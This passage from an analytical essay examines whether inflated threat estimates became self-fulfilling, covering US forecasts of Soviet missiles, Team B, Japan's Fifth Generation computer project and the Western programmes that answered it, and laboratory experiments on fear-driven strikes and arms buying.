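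His two main findings together also help the theory he was attacking. If American leaders expected few Soviet missiles and spent less, they were behaving as the action-reaction model predicts. Wohlstetter wrote that the low forecasts made American inaction seem reasonable. In the earlier worked example of Richardson's equations, both countries settle at 20 units if they see each other correctly. If A sees only two-thirds of B's arms, A settles at 16 and B at 18. The fall in American spending fits this pattern. The Soviet build-up doesn't obviously fit it, but the Soviets began so far behind that Richardson's equations would have predicted a build-up anyway.

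Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in *Foreign Policy* in 1975 with "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson notes in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) that the elder Warnke disputed whether Wohlstetter's data mattered, but not their accuracy. The elder Warnke argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other, so neither could gain by being ahead, and each was copying the other to no purpose. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and continue this restraint if the Soviets froze theirs.

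If Warnke was right that a lead was useless, underestimating the Soviet force by several hundred missiles did little harm, and overestimating it would have mattered just as little if leaders had ignored the estimate. But his argument was about how governments should behave, not whether the Soviets would have stopped building. Wohlstetter's figures gave some reason to doubt that they would, since Soviet construction had accelerated just as the American missile force stopped growing.

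Admirers of Wohlstetter and Warnke were still arguing about Wohlstetter's purpose 45 years later, in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of the figures, insisted that Wohlstetter wanted to supply facts and favoured equal reductions. Warnke's grandson replied that the articles were meant to push the United States into an arms build-up. Wohlstetter wrote in a footnote to the second article that he favoured cutting both sides to "equal lower totals", which supports Jones. Whatever his motive, the result of the count depends on what he chose to include.

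### What the count left out

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, published a reply alongside the second article. They called "invariable overestimation" a straw man and wrote that everyone knew Sputnik had been a surprise.

Wohlstetter answered with a page of quotations, including Stone's own statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". An article in The New York Review of Books on opponents of the SALT arms-control talks made a claim nearly as strong, that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the estimated "worst case". Wohlstetter was clearly right to dispute this. For the missiles and bombers in his sample, the outcome was above the top of the official range 42 times out of 51.

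Halperin and Stone had a stronger case when they objected to counting only launchers and aircraft. The danger from an ICBM force also depends on how many warheads each missile carries and how accurately they land. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird justified Safeguard, an American ABM system, by forecasting that the Soviets might have MIRVs by mid-1971 and a formidable ability to destroy silos by the mid-1970s. But in 1974 the Soviets were still testing MIRVs for their new missiles. American officials had also overestimated Soviet missile defences, and these overestimates helped to justify American MIRVs. In 1967 they had argued for an ABM system that would be ready in time for Chinese ICBMs, but China did not have ICBMs as early as they expected.

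These overestimates matter more than their number suggests, because officials used each one to defend a particular weapon. A historian looking for self-fulfilling beliefs needs to score the forecasts that drove decisions, and other forecasts can't replace them, however many there are. But Halperin and Stone had picked their examples too, and they offered no count of their own. They suggested a pattern that fits most of the record, in which Americans were slow to believe the Soviets could invent a new weapon, then too quick to assume they would mass-produce it, and finally surprised by how long production lasted.

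Their last objection was that Wohlstetter had scored classified forecasts, while Congress and the public often heard something else. Officials could make a threat look large by releasing selected facts, even when the secret estimate was modest. Halperin and Stone noted that the Pentagon had declassified the launcher forecasts Wohlstetter wanted while keeping the rest of the same statements secret, and they filed a request for the rest. This is an important gap in Wohlstetter's method, because an accurate or even low secret estimate does not rule out threat inflation in public.

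The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", objected from the opposite side that average accuracy was the wrong standard when a single mistake could destroy the country. By his account, about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a missile gap in October 1960, and he likened ignoring them to Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. He also compared extra weapons to fire insurance. But the share of analysts who believe something is a poor measure of its probability, and extra missiles, unlike fire insurance, can frighten a rival into attacking.

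### How much the 51 cases can prove

Wohlstetter's period begins just after satellites had shown that the missile gap did not exist. He had a good reason to start there, since he was using the posture statements of McNamara and his successors, and he openly treated the missile gap as an exception. Still, the starting date has a large effect on the results. If we add to his eleven forecasts the four ICBM forecasts for mid-1960 to mid-1963 from the agencies' February 1960 estimate, the middle of the range is too high in 4 cases out of 15, which still looks like a record of underestimation. But the average ratio of forecast to reality rises from 0.67 to about 4.7, which looks like extreme overestimation.

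Both results are correct, and a writer can make the Americans look alarmist by measuring errors as ratios or complacent by counting missiles. The ratios of the early forecasts are huge because the Soviets had so few missiles. A forecast of 170 when there were four was more than forty times the actual number. Counted in missiles, the later errors could be larger. The forecast for mid-1963 was about 310 too high, whereas a forecast of two-thirds of the Soviet force of 1972 would have been about 500 too low.

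Whether a forecast appears too high or too low can also depend on the month used for comparison, because the Soviet force was growing by hundreds of launchers a year. The midpoint of the February 1962 forecast was slightly above the International Institute for Strategic Studies' count of 460 Soviet ICBMs in 1967, but below Wohlstetter's mid-year figure of 570.

The 51 forecasts also amount to far fewer than 51 independent pieces of evidence. If each were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance of two or fewer being too high would be less than one in a trillion. But the eleven ICBM forecasts came from only eight years, three of which supplied two forecasts each, and many covered overlapping periods. A forecaster who wrongly believed in 1965 that the Soviets would soon stop building was wrong about 1967, 1968 and 1970. If the sample contains only one independent test for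 each of the four kinds of weapon, the chance of all four being low is one in sixteen. The true chance is between these two figures, and probably nearer one in sixteen, because the same belief about Soviet aims affected several of the forecasts.

Wohlstetter refuted the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces, though a few clear counterexamples would have been enough to do that. He also showed that Americans badly underestimated one long Soviet build-up. His data are much weaker evidence that Americans generally underestimated Soviet forces.

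### Team B

Wohlstetter warned his readers against going to the opposite extreme. Within two years, critics of American intelligence had used his findings to argue for a new assessment of the Soviet threat.

In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Ford asked the CIA to let independent experts produce a rival estimate. The agency's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in May 1976. Three panels received the secret evidence. One studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. The third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes with Paul Nitze as one of its advisers, became known as Team B, although people also use the name for the whole exercise.

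Pipes's panel concluded that the intelligence agencies had projected American ideas onto the Soviets. In its view, Soviet leaders rejected mutual deterrence and wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The panel's argument resembled Wohlstetter's explanation for the low forecasts but went much further. His data showed that the Soviets had built more missiles than Americans expected, but could not show what the Soviets meant to do with them.

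Many of the panel's claims were wrong. It thought the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they had 235. It also expected a large and growing Soviet economy to support continued military expansion. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, later found that nearly all of its criticisms of the official estimates were mistaken, and that on several important points its corrections had all made the Soviet threat look greater. Kaufmann treats such a run of worst-case errors as a sign of threat inflation. The errors were likely because everyone chosen for the panel already thought the government was underrating the Soviet Union.

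Pipes maintained until the end of his life that Team B had been right about the one question it was asked, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy. The historian Derek Leebaert agrees that it was right on the key issues, despite its errors. They have a point about military doctrine. The political scientist Richard Betts notes that hardly anyone denied that Soviet doctrine for fighting a war was offensive. But he thinks Team B failed to separate doctrine from political intent, and there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders badly wanted to avoid a nuclear war.

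### The window of vulnerability

Team B's most measurable effect was on estimates of missile accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the "circular error probable", the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. In 1974 American intelligence thought that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had an error of about 470 metres. After Team B, the official estimate fell to about 400 metres. When the Soviets began testing improved versions in 1977, the agencies estimated their error at 220 to 280 metres.

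In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Pavel Podvig checks these figures against the papers of Vitaly Kataev, who worked on the defence industry for the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The first missiles had an error of about 650 to 700 metres, and the improved versions 350 to 430. The Soviets did not deploy an ICBM with an error of 220 metres until 1988.

Small differences in accuracy have a large effect on a warhead's chance of destroying a silo. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, its chance of success is 1 − (1/2)^((*R*/CEP)²), where CEP is the circular error probable. The table assumes that *R* is 330 metres and that 85 per cent of warheads work.

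| Circular error probable | One warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads destroy the silo |
|---|---|---|
| 250 metres: American estimate of the improved missiles | 60% | 84% |
| 400 metres: roughly their performance in Soviet tests | 32% | 54% |
| 700 metres: the first Soviet MIRVed missiles | 12% | 23% |

This is only an illustration, but an official estimate from the early 1980s gave similar odds. It put the share of the Minuteman force that two warheads per silo could destroy at 75 to 80 per cent already, and about 90 per cent by the middle of the decade. Americans used the term "window of vulnerability" for the period before their own new missiles would be ready. Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviets barely reached the capability that the agencies had attributed to them ten years earlier.

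The agencies now overestimated numbers as well. Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads from the early 1980s, but in 1981–82 the agencies forecast about 10,000 by 1988. Their forecasts were partly conditional, because they assumed that the Soviets would ignore the SALT II limits, but they also assumed continued growth when Soviet planners intended to level off.

Podvig also argues that the programme was mainly meant to survive an attack and retaliate. The Soviets spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and early warning, and in 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate. This is good evidence that a first strike was not the priority. Some planners may still have wanted the option, since a force that survives an attack is also useful to a country that starts a war. Most of the technical data come from one official's papers. The test flights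 were shorter than a flight to the United States, so accuracy at full range may well have been worse, which would strengthen Podvig's case.

In 1983, a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft effectively dismissed the "window of vulnerability" when it reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. By then, fear of such an attack had contributed to a large American build-up, including the MX and a more accurate submarine missile, the Trident II.

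The first two links of a self-fulfilling belief are therefore fairly well established in this case, and the third is possible. In 1983, after the American build-up had begun, the Soviet Union decided to develop the two missiles that reached an error of 220 metres, and the next year it resumed work on a guided warhead. By 1991 its force looked much more like the one Americans had feared in 1981. But designers improve accuracy in each generation whether or not a rival gives them a reason, and Podvig found that the inertia of the defence industry drove the Soviet programme more than anything else. No Soviet document he cites connects the decisions of 1983 to the American build-up.

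### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scored forecasts can establish the first link better than any other evidence if the forecasts were precise and someone could later count the weapons. For the United States and the Soviet Union, they show that whether estimates were too high or too low depended on the weapon and the decade. A historian therefore can't assume that an American estimate was too high because earlier ones were, or too low because most of Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts were.

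Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't show why either side built its weapons, and it may even mislead about how good the original judgement was. In the mid-1960s the Americans expected the Soviets to settle for a smaller force, and stopped their own at 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Wohlstetter suggested that this may have encouraged the Soviets to build more, because they could now overtake the United States at a price they were willing to pay. If so, the low forecast contributed to the buildup that proved it wrong, and the Soviets might have built fewer missiles had the Americans expected more. He offered this as speculation, and it remains speculation without Soviet decision records.

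## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response

The Japanese government presented its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, an attempt to build intelligent computers, at an international conference in October 1981. It also welcomed foreign visitors and released its results, which makes the project easier to study than the missile race, where historians still lack Soviet records that could settle many arguments. Some Americans thought the project would let Japan dominate the world's computer industry.

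### A bet on logic

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which guided Japanese industrial policy, funded the project. The project's planners had held well over a hundred meetings since 1979. In an account reproduced in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, explains that earlier national projects had tried to catch up with foreign computers, while this one would take bigger risks to produce original science. The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips, respectively. The fifth would stand out for processing knowledge.

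In 1982 MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) under Kazuhiro Fuchi. He borrowed about 40 researchers, all under 35, from leading Japanese computer companies for three years each. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a prototype with a thousand processors.

A logic program lists facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps that an ordinary program would spell out. Suppose a logic program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Yumi's grandparents, the computer applies the rule to the facts and finds Aiko. Each application of a rule is a logical inference. Computers of the early 1980s could make 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT wanted 100 million to 1 billion.

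ICOT hoped to reach that speed through parallel processing, in which many processors work on different parts of a problem at once. Logic programs seemed to suit this because a question often has several possible lines of reasoning, which separate processors can follow. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* treats logical inference as the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing. The researchers therefore designed special machines around a logic language and wrote an operating system in it. The design was risky because the machines would lose much of their value if programmers preferred other languages or ordinary computers improved quickly enough.

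### The forecast that reached Americans

Most Americans who heard of the project did so through Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. McCorduck had written a history of AI.

Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing the book for the New York Times, quoted its forecasts. The new machines would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, translate, and become "an engine for the new wealth of nations". Even if Japan fell short of its full design, it would probably achieve enough to make competing with it pointless. The United States would become "the first great post-industrial agrarian society".

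An extract in Creative Computing (1984) compared the computers most people knew to bicycles and said that "The Japanese are planning the miracle product", meaning knowledge. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* said that Fuchi and 40 researchers would introduce machines capable of intelligent reasoning in ten years if all went to schedule.

These forecasts mostly repeated ICOT's own targets. A target is poor evidence of what a research project will deliver, especially when its planners have said they are taking unusual risks. The book's theory of intelligence also gave a reason to doubt the forecasts. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that intelligence depends less on reasoning power than on a mass of facts, rules of thumb and experience, which faster inference would not supply.

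John McCarthy, who invented the AI programming language Lisp, made a much better forecast in a review for Reason (1983). He expected ICOT to build parallel machines for logic programming, which he thought was straightforward engineering. He doubted that it could shift computing towards the intelligent use of knowledge in ten years, because that required discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he learned that nobody there was working on common sense, his own field. He also objected to "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive.

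McCarthy's review shows that an informed outsider could already tell in 1983 that Feigenbaum and McCorduck's forecast was inflated. The forecast may still have been sincere, and Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project better than most Americans did. But he had long received money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which he recommended to Congress as one answer to Japan, and he had helped to found Teknowledge, a company that later won work under DARPA's new programme.

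### What ICOT had to show for it

The project ended in March 1993, a year later than planned.

| Forecast in 1983 | Result by 1993 |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | About 200,000 for each processor board, or 200 million for a thousand boards working in perfect parallel |
| Conversation in ordinary language, speech and pictures | Experimental software for understanding language |
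| An "engine for the new wealth of nations" | Little commercial use; MITI gave the software away |
| America falls hopelessly behind | The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering had grown |

The speed in the first row is calculated from figures in Kahaner's summary and assumes a thousand fully busy processors, which real programs would rarely have achieved. The judgement in the last row comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's programme.

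ICOT met its engineering goals more fully than its reputation suggests. Its first language, Prolog, proved badly suited to parallel work, so ICOT's researchers designed another and built a complete operating system with it. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the enormous gains from parallelism and the use of logic to design hardware and software together. The Los Angeles Times (1989) had reported that the project was moving away from AI, but it also quoted Ewing Lusk of Argonne National Laboratory, who thought the project was "pretty much on track".

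ICOT's supporters were less sure that anyone needed what it had built. Shapiro (1992) found that the applications showed that logic programming was practical but not clearly superior. He blamed this partly on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed them, and wanted people with real problems to try the software. That was difficult because most of the large programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. Engineers began moving them to ordinary Unix computers in earnest only after the main project had ended.

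Shapiro was not a neutral judge, since his own work had influenced ICOT's choice of programming language. He described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Specialists in logic programming took turns praising the project and urging the officials to keep ICOT open. Because Shapiro admired the project, his admission that ICOT had not proved its case is more persuasive.

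A New York Times story of June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said the project was "fizzling to a close". Fuchi told the newspaper that critics had once called the project reckless and now attacked it for missing its grand goals. The story also gave the usual defence, that the project had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counts only around 100 young engineers employed on it, so the larger figures must include people elsewhere. The training was a benefit, but almost any large research project would have provided it.

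The project was closer to right about parallel machines than about logic. AI later came to depend on chips that do many calculations at once, but they mostly run neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules.

### Four responses

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was the largest American response. President Reagan signed its first funding into law on 8 December 1983, and DARPA spent $1 billion on it over ten years. It was meant to produce machine intelligence and three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

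Private industry responded with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, was so alarmed by the Japanese plan that he wrote to the presidents of American computer companies. Partly because of his warnings, William Norris of Control Data called together eighteen industry leaders in early 1982. They agreed to share research on computer-aided design, computer architecture, software and chip packaging. MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies and spent about $300 million over the next eight years.

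Companies that cooperated risked antitrust lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which limited damages to actual losses for registered research ventures. More than 173 consortia had registered by 1991, so the act affected far more than MCC. MCC had opened a year before the act passed, which shows that companies could cooperate without it, although Roland and Shiman mention a suggestion that IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC because of recent antitrust trouble.

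Britain considered joining Japan's project before deciding to compete with it. Japan invited Britain to take part, and a British government mission attended the Tokyo conference in October 1981 to explore the offer. Britain instead set up the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who led the committee that proposed it. The programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, of which the government paid about £200 million. Its stated purpose was to respond to the Fifth Generation, but it covered chips and software engineering as well as AI.

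The European Community's ESPRIT programme also began in 1984. Its first phase cost about 1.5 billion European currency units, and industry paid half. ESPRIT was meant to close Europe's gap with the United States and Japan in information technology. European officials were already discussing joint research with large electronics companies before ICOT opened, so Japan is a weaker explanation for ESPRIT than for Alvey.

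ICOT was still small when these programmes began. It spent about 8 billion yen in its first three years, roughly $33 million at the exchange rates of the time, while DARPA asked for $50 million for Strategic Computing's first year alone. Ishikawa puts ICOT's total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. Converting at the strong yen of the early 1990s raises that dollar figure, but it is still less than half of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing.

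### Cause or selling point

Strategic Computing grew out of plans older than the Japanese announcement. Robert Kahn had agreed to run DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He thought research on chips, parallel computers and AI was ready for rapid progress after the budget cuts of the 1970s. In autumn 1981 he proposed a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, just as Japan was presenting its own. Roland and Shiman call the timing a coincidence.

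The argument for the programme changed across the surviving drafts. In his September 1982 proposal, Kahn justified the programme by competition with Japan. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on basic AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main foreign danger.

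| Draft | Main foreign rival | Proposed cost of the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japan | $648–730 million |
| May 1983 | Soviet Union | $689 million |

The second figure is the midpoint of the first range. If fear of Japan had determined how much DARPA wanted, the amount should have changed when the rival did.

Cooper did not believe the argument he made about Japan. He and Kahn visited the country and concluded that it was far behind in computing and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper later told the historians, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private meetings with members of Congress. He also said he had gone to Japan to collect material for it. The missile-gap estimators mostly believed their own figures, so this is a clearer case of deliberate exaggeration.

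Cooper was speaking years later, when the Fifth Generation was known to have disappointed, and he may have remembered himself as more sceptical than he was. But officials seldom volunteer that they misled Congress, so his admission is more credible. Kahn's position was less clear. Roland and Shiman count the Japanese announcement among his reasons for wanting a bigger budget, since DARPA could not be certain that the United States would keep its lead.

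Others, including Dertouzos and Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, were sincerely worried about the Japanese project. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Battista wanted DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested, and this pressure from Congress is the best evidence that Japan made a difference.

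Western alarm about the project also had a basis outside AI. Japanese companies had already taken much of the American market in cars and consumer electronics and were overtaking American firms in memory chips, so it was reasonable to worry about the next industry. The Pentagon's programme to improve military chips, which began in 1979, shows that concern about Japanese electronics was influencing policy before ICOT existed. The mistake was to assume that success in manufacturing would carry over to a research problem that nobody knew how to solve.

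Roland and Shiman name four causes of Strategic Computing: Kahn's technical ideas, Reagan's military build-up, Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They think it futile to guess what would have happened without any one of them. But the causes affected different parts of the programme. Kahn's ideas explain the choice of technologies, and Cooper's need to sell the programme explains the military applications. The Fifth Generation probably mattered most in Congress, where it made approval faster and easier. Without it, DARPA might have received less money or waited longer, but it would have asked for much the same programme.

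DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before the work was finished, and it never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its files. They found many documents in the attics and garages of former employees. Their account of the agency's motives is therefore well supported but incomplete, and it has much less detail on how individual members of Congress decided.

### Did Japan speed up?

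A self-fulfilling belief needs the rival to respond. If Strategic Computing and the other programmes had provoked Japan, MITI should have added money, shortened the schedule or started a larger project. Kahaner's summary gives the budget by stage:

| Financial years | Total, in billions of yen | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1985–88 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 1989–91 | 21 | 7.0 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

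Spending doubled soon after the Western programmes began, but this was consistent with the stages MITI had planned in 1981, because building subsystems and a prototype costs more than basic research. McCarthy noted in 1983 that ICOT was due to grow in its later phases. Foreign competition may also have been a useful argument in MITI's yearly budget negotiations with the Ministry of Finance, but nothing in Furukawa's account suggests that it changed the plan.

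The schedule is also evidence against a race. MITI extended the final stage from three years to four for evaluation and improvements, and halved the annual budget in the extra year. It then offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, and paid for two more years of work to spread it. Japan did begin another research programme, Real World Computing, in 1992, but that was almost a decade after Strategic Computing began and just as the Fifth Generation was ending. The West therefore overestimated the project and responded at home, but there is no sign of a spiral.

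Neither ICOT nor DARPA achieved the machine intelligence that had been forecast. Although the two governments had different motives and methods, their programmes ran into the same technical limits. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, but the naval system produced useful planning software. By the early 1990s, Strategic Computing had shifted to high-performance computing, much as ICOT had shifted from AI to parallel machines.

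### An open project in an allied country

Japan was an American ally and depended on the United States for its defence, so MITI had little reason to fear an American robot vehicle, though Soviet officers might have. Most of the contest was commercial. A company that falls behind can lose sales or go bankrupt, but it can also license a rival's technology, hire its engineers or move into another market. A country that fears a nuclear first strike has no such choices, so it has more reason to arm against an unlikely threat.

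An exaggerated commercial threat can also do less harm than an exaggerated military one. Extra missiles have little use if the enemy turns out to be weak, but computing research may still be worth the money. DARPA's funding improved speech recognition, gave universities a way to make their own experimental chips, and helped companies build working parallel computers. However, the money and people could have gone to other work. McCarthy thought hopes of quick applications had already drawn too many students away from basic research.

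ICOT's openness makes the overestimate more surprising. American intelligence needed satellites to learn that most suspected Soviet missile sites were empty, whereas McCarthy could walk into ICOT and ask what its staff were doing. Foreign researchers visited, MITI held public conferences, and anybody could read the project's targets. Better information about the Soviet Union would have helped in 1960, but Congress still found the alarming account of Japan more persuasive in 1983, when good information was available. Openness can correct an error only if decision-makers consult the evidence and have some reason to prefer a less alarming conclusion.

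The history of one programme can show that an inflated threat does not always produce a spiral, but not how often it does or which feature of this case prevented one. Japan was an ally, competed mainly for sales and published its work, and any one of these might have been enough to keep MITI from reacting. MITI might also have reacted if logic programming had worked well enough to be worth a race.

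## Laboratory and survey experiments on fear and arming

We can't tell from the history of Japan's computer project which of its features prevented a spiral, but an experimenter can change one feature at a time and compare the results. These experiments are less realistic, however, since most participants were students playing for small sums or members of the public answering survey questions.

### Striking first out of fear

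In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game in which nobody gains from an attack. Two strangers start with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either can attack by pressing a button. If neither does, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer attack. A player who presses always ends up with less than if neither had pressed, so the only reasons to press are fear and spite.

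To separate these motives, the experimenters gave some players an opponent who could not strike. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up study, reports that only one of 26 such players pressed the button. When both players could strike, almost half pressed it.

This game is close to a Stag Hunt. Assuming each player is equally likely to be first when both press, pressing earns more on average whenever the other player is more than 18 per cent likely to press. If that likelihood is 50 per cent, a player can expect about 1,175 yen from pressing and 1,000 from waiting. The frightened players were therefore right about the danger, but only because so many others were frightened too.

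The follow-up, with 176 students at Hokkaido University, reduced the possible losses. Players started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if struck, which raised the threshold from 18 to 33 per cent. Only 19.3 per cent struck, so players who struck out of fear earned less on average than they would have by waiting. This fits the theory that fear spreads less easily when people lose less by being exploited. But in a third version, *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), the threshold was higher still, at 40 per cent, and about 40 per cent of individuals struck. Comparing these studies provides only weak evidence, because players were not randomly assigned to them.

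Mifune and his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people fear groups more than individuals. They recruited 399 students, some of whom played in teams of three and had five minutes to agree on a decision. Individuals facing a team struck no more often than individuals facing each other. But teams facing an individual struck about twice as often, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that the teams may have expected a lone opponent to panic and strike first. If so, the stronger side attacked because it overestimated the weaker side's fear. A simpler explanation is that the teams had more to lose in total.

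*Preemptive Strikes* varied the risk of attack and found that a higher risk led to more strikes, partly because it reduced hope. However, *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) found in a first experiment with groups that people facing a possible attack felt intense fear but did not strike more often, so fear of a rival may not be enough to produce a response.

### Buying weapons

The button game has no weapons to buy, but *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added them in an experiment with 228 students in Australia, who played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a rocket, which the instructions called a "token". A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90 per cent of later ones.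 If the striker had fewer, only the striker suffered these losses, and if the numbers were equal, both players did.

Standard game theory predicts no rockets and no strikes, because both cost money and neither earns any. The students bought rockets and struck anyway.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
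| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| Rockets are visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| The same head start, but the players can trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

In the first two versions, 82 per cent of the students who bought rockets said they wanted security, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to attack. People with no quarrel armed out of fear, as the spiral model predicts. In 12 of the 29 pairs with visible rockets, both players bought one in every round and neither attacked, so each spent AU$12 on weapons that only cancelled out the other's.

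But the results also support the deterrence model. In the other 17 pairs with visible rockets, one player fell behind at some point. The player who was ahead struck in 13 of these pairs, and in nine of those 13 did so as soon as the lead appeared. Restraint was therefore dangerous even though most players armed only for safety.

Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer but did not reduce spending. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was behind at some point, but neither player struck, presumably because the stronger player did not know they were ahead. Khrushchev's secrecy similarly protected a weak Soviet force. The result is evidence against the idea that openness would have calmed the missile race, at least for a side that was behind.

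However, the players with hidden opponents had no estimate, whereas American officials had one that was far too high. Abbink and colleagues never gave anyone a false count, but their game could easily test a self-fulfilling belief. An experimenter could tell one player that an opponent with two rockets had ten, then record what both players bought.

The fourth version added trade. Each round, the players could replace their lottery winnings by agreeing how to divide AU$7, which was more than their two lotteries could pay together. They nearly always split it equally. A strike ended the bargaining for good. With trade, the strike rate fell from 70 to 27 per cent, but spending on rockets did not change significantly. Trading partners may therefore avoid attacking each other but still race to arm. In another laboratory game, *The Costs of Conflict*, players cooperated nearly a third more when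 the damage from a conflict depended on how many arms they had bought.

In the laboratory, the political scientist Kai Quek compared two standard explanations of war. These were private information, such as not knowing a rival's strength, and the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference. A false forecast that a rival will soon be much stronger, which is mostly what the missile gap was, may therefore be more dangerous than a wrong count of its weapons today.

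### How well reassurance works

In a laboratory version of Baliga and Sjöström's game, letting players communicate made them less likely to choose strategies that lead to an arms race. This agrees with the model, though fear seldom spreads to everyone in the laboratory games as it does in the model's worst case. Even in the original button game, about half of the players did not press the button.

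*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested a later model by Andrew Kydd in which two players meet twice, first over a smaller stake and then over a larger one. As in his earlier model, cooperation reassures the other player only if it carries some risk, but not too much. If the first stake is medium-sized, only peaceful players cooperate, so they can recognise each other. Kydd concluded that two peaceful states can always find such a stake, however much they distrust each other at first.

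Medium stakes worked best in the laboratory, but players cooperated less than Kydd's model predicts. They remained quite unsure of each other even after the most credible signals, and two peaceful players often ended up competing. Initial distrust also made cooperation significantly harder, although in the model peaceful players can overcome it by starting with a smaller stake. A false alarm may therefore do lasting damage even if a government later tries to reassure its rival.

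### Seeing the rival's side

In 1961 the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who had visited the Soviet Union, wrote that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College study, finds the same kind of mirror image between the United States and China today. A natural remedy is to ask people to consider the other side's point of view.

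Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China to study whether people fail to realise that their own country's defensive steps look threatening to the other. They found evidence of this failure in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents. They also tested perspective-taking as a remedy. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people supported, but often shifted support towards escalation. The researchers think perspective-taking backfires when people see the rival as a threat to their identity and goals.

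The Stag Hunt may also explain why accurate perspective-taking can make people more hawkish. Someone who understands that a rival is frightened should think better of its motives but also expect it to arm, and in a Stag Hunt, expecting a rival to arm is a reason to arm too.

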